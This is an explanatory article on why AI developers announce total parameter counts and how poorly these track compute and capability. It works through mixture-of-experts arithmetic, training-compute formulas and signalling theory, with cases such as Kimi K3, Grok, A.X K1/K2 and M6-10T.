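# Headline parameter counts: why AI developers announce them and how poorly they track capability and risk

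## What is a parameter count, and how do total and active parameters differ?

A parameter count is the number of adjustable numerical values in an artificial neural network. AI developers often introduce a new language model by this figure. A "70-billion-parameter model", for example, stores seventy billion such values. The share of these values used in any one calculation depends on the model's design, and in some very large models it is about three percent. Two models with the same headline count can therefore differ thirtyfold in the arithmetic used to train them.

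### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing nodes, and every connection between two nodes has a strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this strength a "weight", which for most purposes means the same thing as "parameter". An algorithm sets the weights during training. When the network makes a mistake, the algorithm adjusts them slightly in the direction that would have made the mistake smaller. After a very large number of these adjustments, the weights encode what the model has learned.

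A language model's mistakes are bad guesses about text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The number of tokens per word varies widely by language. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) measured about 2.1 tokens per word of Hindi and 5.0 per word of Malayalam for an NVIDIA model's tokenizer in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. Since a model computes token by token, the same sentence can take more than twice as much computation in one language as in another.

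Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of text for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines it through further training on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training normally changes the values of the parameters but not their number. For example, Raj and colleagues at the Indian company Gnani.AI used a round of reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 48.7 to 84.8 percent, while its parameter count stayed at 31.75 billion. After training comes inference, when someone types a question and the finished model computes an answer with its parameters fixed.

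### One token's path through a mixture-of-experts model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers each have two main parts. The attention part lets each token draw on other tokens in the text. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through both parts in full in every layer, so the model uses nearly all of its parameters to process each token.

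A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many, called experts, and adds a small component, the router, that chooses among them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the design of one such model, Kimi K2, in *Kimi K2* (2025). Of the model's 61 layers, 60 use experts.

A token reaches the feed-forward stage as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router, which has learned parameters of its own, uses this list to score each of the layer's 384 experts and selects the eight with the highest scores. Those eight experts each process the list separately. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores, and adds the output of one "shared" expert that runs for every token. The parameters of the other 376 experts still take up memory but aren't used for this token. The result moves on to the next layer, where a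 different router picks from a different set of 384 experts.

The model may send the next token to entirely different experts, so a long text uses all of them and training updates them all. The name is a little misleading, because experts do not specialize neatly in areas such as mathematics or grammar.

With this picture the two counts are easy to define. Total parameters are all the parameters in the model, idle or not. Active parameters are the ones that take part in processing a single token. If S stands for the parts that run for every token, E for the number of experts the router can choose from, k for the number it does choose and P for the parameters in one expert, then for a model with L such layers:

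```
total  = S + L × E × P
active = S + L × k × P
```

The two lines differ only in that the first uses E and the second uses k. An expert in Kimi K2 has about 44 million parameters, if it consists of the three matrices usual in this family of designs, each 7,168 by 2,048. Sixty layers of 384 experts then have about 1.01 trillion parameters, nearly all of the 1.04 trillion that the developers report. Counting only the eight active experts in each layer gives 21 billion. The parts that always run make up the remaining 11 billion or so of the model's 32.6 billion active parameters.

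Sparsity is the share of parameters not used for a given token, or 1 minus active divided by total. Kimi K2 has about 32 billion active parameters out of about 1 trillion, so its sparsity is about 96.8 percent. Many researchers use the word for a different quantity. In the *Kimi K2* paper, "sparsity" means the number of experts divided by the number that run, which is 384 / 8 = 48.

### How much computing power a training run takes

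Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. For pre-training there is a standard approximation:

```
pre-training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
```

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure of roughly six operations per parameter per training token for dense models. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online guide to training large models, derives it step by step. Almost all the computation in a transformer is matrix multiplication. When the model reads a token, it multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. These two operations per parameter make up the "forward pass", which is all that inference requires.

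Training also needs a "backward pass" to find out how each parameter should change. It consists of two calculations, each as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which gives the correction to make. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to calculate the corrections for the layer before it. The forward pass takes two operations and the backward pass takes four, for a total of six.

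An idle expert takes no part in either pass for that token, so the formula uses active parameters. For the same reason, *Estimation*, the method notes for a database of AI models run by the research group Epoch AI, says to count only the active experts of an MoE model.

For Kimi K2, the result is 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters and the same 15.5 trillion training tokens would need about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 31 times as much. The table compares these figures with estimates that *UberWeb* (2026) gives for two other models, using the same formula.

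| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Trinity Large (MoE) | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (MoE) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Hypothetical dense model | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 9.3 × 10^25 |

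Trinity Large has fifty times as many total parameters as Qwen3-8B but took less compute to pre-train. The dense trillion-parameter model is hypothetical, but Apertus, a multilingual model with 70 billion parameters, is a real dense model that shows a similar difference. Its developers counted its operations in detail in *Apertus* (2025) and arrived at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, more than twice the figure for Kimi K2, which has about fifteen times as many total parameters.

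The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, and this work grows with the length of the text. According to How To Scale Your Model, the ratio of this omitted work to the rest in a typical dense model is the text length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). At a width of 8,192, the formula misses about 6 percent of the total for passages of 4,096 tokens and about half for passages of 64,000 tokens.

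The formula also covers only pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds separate calculations for post-training. Training on selected examples again takes six operations per active parameter per token, for every pass through the examples. Reinforcement learning takes about ten for each token the model writes, because the model first writes an answer (one forward pass), a reference copy of the model evaluates it (another forward pass), and then the ordinary training step follows. A developer who does a great deal of reinforcement learning will have used noticeably more compute than the pre-training formula gives.

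### Even the active count depends on convention

The number of active parameters is nearly a plain fact about a model, but it depends on how one counts the embeddings. These are a table at the model's input with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. The Gnani.AI model has 163,072 vocabulary entries and 2,688 numbers per row, so the table contains about 438 million parameters, but each token uses only one row.

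Raj and colleagues report 31.75 billion total parameters and 3.31 billion active ones. They exclude the input embeddings, following the convention of NVIDIA, whose model they built on. Including the embeddings raises the active count to 3.75 billion, and using that count in the compute formula would give a result 13 percent higher for the same training run.

NVIDIA's convention seems better for estimating compute, since looking up an embedding row takes no arithmetic, and Epoch AI assigns the lookup zero FLOP. But researchers have not settled on it, and they also disagree about whether to count embeddings in dense models and in total counts. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their measure of model size, while the "Chinchilla" study included them. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under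 Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) excludes them from both the total and the active count. The choice hardly matters for a model the size of Kimi K2, but it can change the numbers a good deal for a small model with a large vocabulary.

### What an MoE model costs to run

Liew and colleagues describe the usual shorthand: total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters influence how much computation it takes to run. Epoch AI estimates that an MoE model costs less to run than a dense model with the same total parameter count, but more than a dense model with the same active count. By that estimate, Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, costs more to run than a dense model with 32 billion parameters.

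One rule of thumb is that an "8-way sparse" model, with eight times as many total as active parameters, costs about as much as a dense model half its total size. A 4-way sparse model costs about as much as a dense one 65 percent of its size. Mixtral 8x22B, an MoE model with 140 billion total parameters, runs two of its eight experts per token, so it costs about as much as a dense model with roughly 90 billion parameters.

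These figures apply when the model is writing short texts quickly. For the model to write quickly, the operator has to spread it over many chips and handle fewer requests at once. The chips then spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory and sending data to each other, and doing less arithmetic does little to speed up those transfers. When the model is reading a prompt, it can process all the tokens in parallel, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the cost follows the active count. Epoch AI worked out its rule on models with eight or sixteen large experts. Kimi K2, with 384 small experts and about 32 times as many total as active parameters, is far outside that range, so any figure for it would be a guess.

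### Who can check the count

Whether outsiders can verify these figures depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, most releases do not include the training data or the training pipeline. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a somewhat stricter standard for open-weight models, which also requires the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model. With these, outsiders can count total and active parameters by adding up the sizes of the matrices. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 this way, both as a base model and after post-training. The number of training tokens can't be determined from the parameters, so an outsider's estimate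 of training compute still depends on what the developer reports.

Users of a closed model see only the text they send and the text they get back, and more than one model may produce the reply. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models of different sizes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so even someone inside the company could not give a single parameter count for it.

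## Why do developers announce total parameters?

Developers started leading with parameter counts when these were a better guide than they are now. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 as a model with 175 billion parameters, "10x more than any previous non-sparse language model". GPT-3 was dense, so its total and active parameter counts were practically the same, and a reader who knew the number of training tokens could work out the training compute from the headline count. Size was also the subject of the research, which compared models of several sizes and found that their average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with the number of parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduced that chart and called GPT-3 "the largest known dense language model", over 100 times the size of GPT-2.

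Both descriptions rightly limit the record to dense models, since mixture-of-experts models had already reached higher total parameter counts. Google's GShard had more than 600 billion total parameters in 2020, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's parameter count in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's in 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also omitted the hardware, training compute and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" for all of these omissions.

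Chinese companies, most of which publish their models' weights, revived the practice of announcing total parameter counts. Kimi K2 passed a trillion total parameters in July 2025. Alibaba followed in September with Qwen3-Max-Preview, and DeepSeek launched its first trillion-parameter model, V4, in late April 2026. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reported this as a race to narrow the gap with American companies and described parameters as "a primary measure of an AI's capabilities". The article discloses that Alibaba owns Chang's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*.

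### Signals, cheap talk and claims that anyone can check

Economists have two standard models of how far to believe someone who has an interest in looking good. One comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's example, a weak worker is worth 1 to an employer and a strong worker is worth 2. Education doesn't make either more productive, but an amount y costs a weak worker y and a strong worker only y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

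```
weak workers don't bother if   2 − y*   < 1,  so y* > 1
strong workers do bother if    2 − y*/2 > 1,  so y* < 2
```

Any education requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. If education cost both groups the same, any requirement high enough to deter the weak would also deter the strong. Expense alone is therefore not enough, and a signal is informative only when it is harder for the weak to send.

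In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied messages that nobody can check and that don't themselves affect either side's payoff. The speaker knows some value x, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to act on x exactly, while the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were x + b. When b is small, the speaker can still get a rough message across. If b is 0.1 and losses grow with the square of the error, an equilibrium can have at most two distinct messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Finer messages would tempt the speaker to exaggerate, and the listener knows it. Once b reaches 0.25, the listener should ignore the speaker. Claims that can't be checked can therefore be informative, but only if the two sides' interests are close enough.

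The two theoretical models apply to separate questions about parameter counts. Crawford and Sobel's concerns whether the stated number is true. This is rarely in doubt for an open-weight model, because outsiders can count the parameters and would soon catch a lie. For a closed or unfinished model, the total is cheap talk because outsiders can't check it.

By the standard of Spence's model, a large total is a poor signal of a strong developer even when it is accurate. More active parameters or more training tokens require more compute, which a weaker developer has less of. Adding idle experts raises the total but requires only memory, some engineering skill and hardly any extra arithmetic. In 2021, Alibaba trained M6, a ten-trillion-parameter model, on 512 GPUs. *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese commentary published by TMTPost in August 2026, judges M6 weaker than today's small open models.

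Moonshot AI wrote of its latest model that routing and optimisation become "first-order challenges" when so few of the experts run, and a team that couldn't solve them would presumably end up with a bad model. But a good model and a bad one could both be announced with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it would take testing to tell them apart.

### Kimi K3: a total on 16 July, an active count on 27 July

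Moonshot AI announced its successor to Kimi K2 on 16 July 2026. The announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), opens with the size, 2.8 trillion parameters, and calls the model "the world's first open 3T-class model". It also says that a Kimi model had been the largest open model in nine of the previous twelve months. The company said that 16 of 896 experts run for each token but did not give the number of active parameters. It promised to release the weights by 27 July and to describe the architecture further in a technical report.

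For eleven days, nobody outside the company could download the "open" model. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a countdown page on the site where developers share models, carried the "3T-class" label while 230 people waited for the files. In *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, DeepLearning.AI, an education company, listed the active parameter count as undisclosed and estimated it at 50 billion. That estimate equals the total multiplied by the share of experts that run, 2.8 trillion × 16/896.

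The weights came out on 27 July, as promised, and with them a specification table in the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The active count was 104 billion, more than double the estimate. The table makes it possible to see what went wrong. K3 has 93 layers, of which 92 use experts, and each expert takes in a list of 3,584 numbers and has an inner width of 3,072. If an expert consists of the usual three matrices, the sums are:

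```
one expert          = 3 × 3,584 × 3,072          ≈ 33 million
all experts         = 92 × 896 × 33 million      ≈ 2.72 trillion
experts that run    = 92 × 16 × 33 million       ≈ 49 billion
parts always on     = 104 billion − 49 billion   ≈ 55 billion
```

The shortcut was about right for the experts but left out nearly all the parameters used for every token, such as those in attention and the shared experts. In Kimi K2 those parts had about 11 billion parameters, so they had grown roughly fivefold. Anyone who put 50 billion into the formula for pre-training compute would have got half the true figure.

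By leaving out the active parameter count, Moonshot AI understated how much more work K3 does per token than K2. The total grew by a factor of 2.7, while the active count grew by a factor of 3.2. Moonshot AI also wrote that it had "scaled up" sparsity. That is true by its own definition, total experts divided by active experts, which rose from 48 to 56. By the definition used here, the idle share of all parameters, sparsity fell slightly, from about 96.8 to 96.3 percent. The company never explained why it held back the active count, but it may simply have been saving the architectural details for the technical report.

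Early coverage of Kimi K3 highlighted its total parameter count. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), published in *Fortune* on the evening of the announcement, incorrectly gave the total as 2.7 trillion and explained that more parameters generally mean a model can handle more complex reasoning. Two days later, the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called K3 "currently the world's largest open-source model by parameter count". It appeared nine days before anyone could download the model and doesn't mention experts or active parameters.

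Publishing the active count changed little. In *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, published by the business news service Yicai on 28 July, Lv (2026) reported the 104 billion active parameters several paragraphs below a headline that rounds the total up.

Still, the K3 total was fairly trustworthy even before the release, because Moonshot AI had named a date when outsiders could check it. A false figure would have embarrassed the company within two weeks.

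### Grok: totals that nobody outside can check

On 14 November 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, spoke by video to a conference held by the investment firm Baron Capital. He said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model. According to the Singju Post's transcript, *Fireside Chat Elon Musk at Ron Baron's 32nd Baron Investment Conference*, he also predicted that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world "by a significant margin on every metric", but added "I might be wrong". He gave the first quarter of 2026 as the date.

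More figures followed, from Musk and from SpaceX.

| Date | Model | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion |
| November 2025 | Grok 5, in training | 6 trillion |
| April 2026 | Two of seven models in training | 6 trillion and 10 trillion |
| May 2026 | Next-generation Grok, in SpaceX's listing documents | "multiple trillions" |
| June 2026 | "v8-small", the model then serving users on X | 0.5 trillion |
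| June 2026 | V9, the base of Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion |

The April figures come from iFeng's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), which notes that Musk did not say which of the two largest models would become Grok 5. The June figures come from *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS that quotes Musk's post saying Grok 4.5 is "based on our 1.5T V9 foundation model". The September figure is the least reliable because its source, Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026), a German news item written with AI assistance, attributes it to Musk at second hand.

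As of 7 December 2026, xAI had not released Grok 5, more than eight months after the end of the quarter Musk had named. Several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing. According to iFeng, the company has never officially published Grok 5's final total parameter count, active parameter count or training compute.

Nobody can download any of the models in the table, so the figures rest on the word of Musk and SpaceX. They also come without active parameter counts, which a reader would need to calculate how much compute any of these models took. The 6 trillion figure is weaker still, because it described a model in training. Everyone can see a missed release date, but if the company changed the design or released a different model under the same name, the original statement would never be shown to be false.

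Musk does not simply inflate the number to impress people, though. Musk also volunteered that the Grok serving users had half a trillion parameters, one-sixth of the figure given for Grok 4, and said in the Baron interview that 6 trillion was not the whole story and that intelligence per gigabyte was an important metric. If the figures are right, they also undercut the idea that bigger is better, because Grok 4.5, which Musk's company presented in July as its smartest model so far, has half the parameters that Musk had given for Grok 4.

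The coverage mostly left out this caution. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* (2025) put "jaw-dropping" in the headline and reproduced a social-media post that equated doubling the parameters with doubling the training data. A developer can double either one without changing the other. Michael Dell, whose company sells AI servers, publicly thanked Musk for the "massive" 6 trillion parameters.

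SpaceX was vaguer in the documents for its stock-market listing. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reported that in May 2026 SpaceX told prospective shareholders the next generation of Grok would scale to "multiple trillions of parameters", which it called a "step change" in reasoning and intelligence. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts vague messages from a speaker with something to gain, but legal liability is a more ordinary explanation. American law makes a company liable to share buyers for material misstatements in these documents, and a range is harder to get wrong than a single number. It therefore seems reasonable to give "multiple trillions" more weight than 6 trillion, even though it is less exact.

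### Who the announcements are for

The best-documented audience for these figures is investors. Musk gave the 6 trillion figure at an investors' conference. His host, Ron Baron, said on stage that his side had put $350 million into Musk's social-media and AI businesses and that the stake was now worth $700 million. The listing documents are also written for investors. Both Musk and SpaceX presented size to investors as a reason to expect better AI. The timing suggests that Moonshot AI also had investors in mind, but its K3 announcement makes no pitch to shareholders. The company had raised $2 billion in May at a valuation above $20 billion, and was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong when it released K3.

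The nearest thing to evidence on whether investors respond to parameter counts is *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank. It examines how share prices moved after two Chinese releases, R1 and K3. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated, so Taboga measured the change between the market closes on 24 and 27 January. For K3, where the reaction was almost immediate, the window runs from 15 to 17 July 2026. The returns are raw price changes, not adjusted for what the market would have done anyway.

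| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chipmakers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but the losses were concentrated in different companies. According to Taboga, this was because R1 was news about cost. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on training the base model, excluding earlier research, when outside estimates for comparable American models ran from $79 million to $192 million. If models could generally be trained for that little, the world would need fewer chips than investors had assumed. K3 was priced close to frontier models, so it was news about competition, and rival Chinese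 developers were hurt most. Zhipu AI had held the top score among open-weight models until K3 arrived. Shares of Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, barely moved.

None of this shows that the total parameter count affected share prices. R1 had 671 billion total parameters, about a quarter of K3's 2.8 trillion, but chip shares fell much further after R1 than after K3. They still fell after K3, though a reader who took its size as a sign of growing demand for chips might have expected them to rise.

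But the study is weak evidence on this point. Taboga didn't set out to test the effect of size, and comparing two releases that differ in price, capability, date and nearly everything else could not isolate it. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the K3 window also overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga treats the figures as descriptive, not even as upper bounds on the effect of the releases. Moonshot AI has no listed shares, so the study also can't show how the announcement affected the company's own value.

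Governments are known to repeat developers' parameter counts, but the idea that developers announce them for governments' benefit is an inference. On 21 July the Beijing municipal government republished its article on K3 on its investment-promotion site, where a local company's record helps to advertise the city. Companies have reason to please officials, since Taboga lists state-guided equity funds, public spending on computing infrastructure and vouchers for computing power among the support available to Chinese AI developers. Nothing in Moonshot AI's announcement shows that it had any of this in mind.

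The evidence that developers have rivals in mind is stronger. Moonshot AI compared itself with competitors when it claimed to have held the record for nine months out of twelve, and its announcement included a chart of open-model sizes showing K3 above DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameters. Three days later, Alibaba introduced an early version of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, and promised to release the weights. At most, Alibaba timed this announcement as a reply, since a model of that size takes far longer than three days to train. Alibaba is also one of Moonshot AI's backers, which makes it less clear that it was responding to a rival.

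Announcing total parameters also suits developers who are short of chips, who can lead on size even though they can't lead on training compute. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot AI's president, said at the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". It is natural to guess that this influenced Moonshot's choice of headline, but it is only a guess.

Developers may also announce parameter counts to attract recruits, but this is only an inference. It is plausible that researchers want to work on the biggest models and that companies know it. Musk told the Baron audience that success in AI comes down to talent, hardware and data, but he did not connect talent with model size.

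### The total as a specification

Some customers need to know the total. Anyone who wants to run K3 must fit all 2.8 trillion parameters into memory, including those that are idle. Moonshot AI distributes the weights in a format that uses about four bits per parameter, so the weights alone take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. The company recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators. Dell's section of Hugging Face lists the total as "Model Size", next to the Dell server that can run the model, as a practical specification rather than a boast.

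A developer gains nothing by misleading a customer about how much memory to buy, so their interests nearly coincide. In Crawford and Sobel's model, this gives the customer a reason to trust the announced parameter count even before the files are available.

The explanation covers only part of the practice. It fits the model card of 27 July, which gives total and active counts together when people could start using them. It fits the announcement of 16 July less well, because nobody could install the model that day and a specification doesn't need records or a "3T-class" label that rounds up 2.8 trillion. People who use K3 through Moonshot AI's own service don't need the figure, since they pay per token and Moonshot AI supplies the memory. The explanation doesn't cover Grok 5 either, because SpaceX hasn't given any customer a copy to install.

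### What closed developers gain by silence

The clearest explanation of why a developer would withhold parameter counts is still OpenAI's from 2023, which cites competition before safety. Total and active counts together would let a rival estimate what a model costs to run and, by comparing that with its price, the profit margin. They would also reveal design choices that the developer may have spent heavily on experiments to find. OpenAI didn't give either of these specific reasons, and other companies may have different ones.

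Nearly universal disclosure of model size hasn't happened, although economic theory might suggest it would. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that when sellers can prove their claims, those with good news disclose it, buyers assume the worst of the rest, and eventually nearly everyone discloses. Model size is probably an exception because buyers can try the model. When SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July, Axios' *Scoop* covered its price, speed and benchmark results against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but gave no parameter count, although Musk had posted one ten days earlier. Customers who have that information about price and performance have little reason to hold a missing total against a developer.

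A company that doesn't announce a parameter count can still be known for the size of its models, because other people publish figures. Chang wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models "are estimated to have trillions of parameters". The TMTPost commentary gave nearly 8 trillion for Mythos 5, though in one place it mistakenly credited the model to OpenAI. It also argued that developers compete on parameter counts because the number is intuitive and "hardest to fake", but that is true only of models that people can download. Its example was GPT-6, then unreleased. It introduced the figure of 10 trillion parameters as a rumour, then later treated it as OpenAI's own claim to leadership.

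## How can the total rise without more computing power?

A developer can raise a model's total parameter count by adding experts to every layer while each token still uses the same number of them. The number of parameters active for each token then barely changes.

Adding experts slightly increases computation, because the router has to score every expert, including those it doesn't select. In a model that represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, each additional expert adds 7,168 router parameters that are used for every token. But an expert of the size used in Kimi K2 has 44 million parameters of its own, so the total parameter count grows about 6,000 times faster than the active count.

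### From 192 experts to 256

The South Korean company SK Telecom raised the total number of parameters, but not the number of active ones, between two models it built for a government programme on "sovereign AI". Its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) lists 519 billion total parameters and 33 billion active ones for the first model. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 688 billion total parameters and the same 33 billion active ones for the successor.

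| | A.X K1 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer to choose from | 192 | 256 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Total parameters | 519 billion | 688 billion |
| Active parameters | 33 billion | 33 billion |
| Sparsity | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| Training tokens | about 10 trillion | about 8.5 trillion |
| Training compute, by the standard formula | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The extra experts account for the whole increase. They are the same size as Kimi K2's, about 44 million parameters each, and 60 of the 61 layers use experts.

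```
experts added      = 64 × 60 layers        = 3,840
parameters added   = 3,840 × 44 million    ≈ 169 billion
new total          = 519 + 169 billion     = 688 billion
```

The router's extra active parameters total 64 × 7,168 × 60, or about 28 million, which is less than 0.1% of 33 billion.

The headline figure therefore rose by a third while training compute fell by about 15 percent. The 15 percent is approximate because K2's 8.5 trillion tokens include post-training and K1's 10 trillion do not. K2's pre-training alone took about 8.2 trillion tokens, which makes the fall 18 percent, or 12 percent if K1's total is taken as 9.3 trillion, the sum of the stages SK Telecom lists.

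SK Telecom chose the total number of parameters first and then added experts to reach it. It describes the number of experts as "set to meet the target total-parameter budget derived from the available FLOPs". It chose 256 because a power of two divides evenly among chips. SK Telecom derived the total from its computing budget, using published research on how much sparsity helps, so choosing the total first doesn't make it a marketing figure.

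K2 is the much better model, by more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. The experts probably account for little of the improvement. SK Telecom also changed the attention design and the post-training, and it attributes the improvement mainly to better data. From about 16.2 trillion available tokens, it trained on the half it judged most useful.

### Ten trillion parameters on 512 GPUs

Alibaba had taken the same idea much further in 2021 with M6-10T, a ten-trillion-parameter version of its M6 model. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes 48 layers with 10,240 experts each. Each expert has two matrices of 1,024 by 9,984, or about 20 million parameters, so all 48 × 10,240 experts together have 10.05 trillion. The experts fall into 80 groups. In the earlier Alibaba design that the team followed, each token goes to one expert per group, which would leave more than 99 percent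 of the experts idle for that token.

The main obstacle was memory. Even at two bytes each, ten trillion parameters take up 20 terabytes, while 512 NVIDIA V100s, the type of GPU Alibaba used, have at most about 16 terabytes in total. Lin and colleagues worked around this limit in two stages.

In the first stage, all 48 layers shared one set of parameters. The model did the same calculations as a ten-trillion-parameter model but stored only about 209 billion parameters. It fitted on 256 GPUs, and each training step took 14 seconds.

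In the second stage, the team copied the shared layer 48 times and trained the copies separately, so that their parameters could differ. It kept some of the parameters in the servers' ordinary memory and moved them to the GPUs when needed, which slowed each training step to about 180 seconds.

At the moment of copying, the total rose 48-fold but the model's behaviour did not change, as Lin and colleagues note. The run lasted about ten days and 15,000 steps. If the two step times held throughout, roughly 11,000 of those steps belonged to the first stage, so the model had only about a fiftieth of its ten trillion parameters for about three quarters of its training steps.

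Training used little compute by later standards. NVIDIA rates the V100 at up to 125 trillion operations per second, so 512 of them running at full speed for ten days could have done at most 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than 2 percent of the compute used to pre-train Kimi K2, which has a tenth as many parameters.

There is little evidence of what M6-10T could do. The team measured how well the model predicted text from its own training collection, and it learned more from each example than their earlier one-trillion-parameter model. They left open whether this would make it better at any practical task. Their trial of the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model was not encouraging. After longer training, that model only just beat one a quarter of its size at predicting Wikipedia text, and it did slightly worse at writing summaries.

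### What idle parameters add

Idle parameters are still useful. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs to predict how good a model of a given design will be. Researchers usually measure this by loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss is measured in units called nats, and a fall of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1 percent more probability on average.

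In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a study from Apple, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) fixed training compute and varied model size and sparsity. They define sparsity as the share of experts that are idle, which is close to the share of idle parameters in a large model. When they let the total grow freely, sparser models reached lower loss at every compute budget they tried. As sparsity rose, the best design had more total parameters and fewer active ones. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the model can train on more text within the same compute budget. The larger total also gives the model more room to store what it learns.

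The result changes when memory caps the total parameter count. Abnar and colleagues found that, for a given total and computing budget, loss falls as sparsity rises, then climbs again. A model that is too dense uses its budget on too few tokens, and one that is too sparse does too little computation on each token. The best sparsity rises with the size of the model. Even at a fixed sparsity there is a best total, because a model that is too big for its budget is undertrained.

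The Apple study also found that, among models with equal loss, the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, perhaps because they do less computation per token when they answer.

SK Telecom relied on a different scaling law, from *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). That study kept the number of active experts fixed and varied the total from 2 to 256, using 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP of compute. At every compute level, loss fell steadily as the active share shrank, down to the smallest share tested, 0.8 percent. The advantage of a smaller share grew with compute.

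Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Slicing and Dicing*, using more than 2,000 training runs on models of up to 6.6 billion total parameters. Loss was still improving when the experts held 128 times as many parameters as a token used. As a control, the team split the ordinary feed-forward network into small parts that all ran for every token, without adding parameters, and the models got worse. So the benefit seems to come from the additional parameters rather than from dividing the network.

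Liew and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on the same number of tokens. Total parameters alone explained 93 percent of the variation in their loss, and active parameters alone explained 64 percent.

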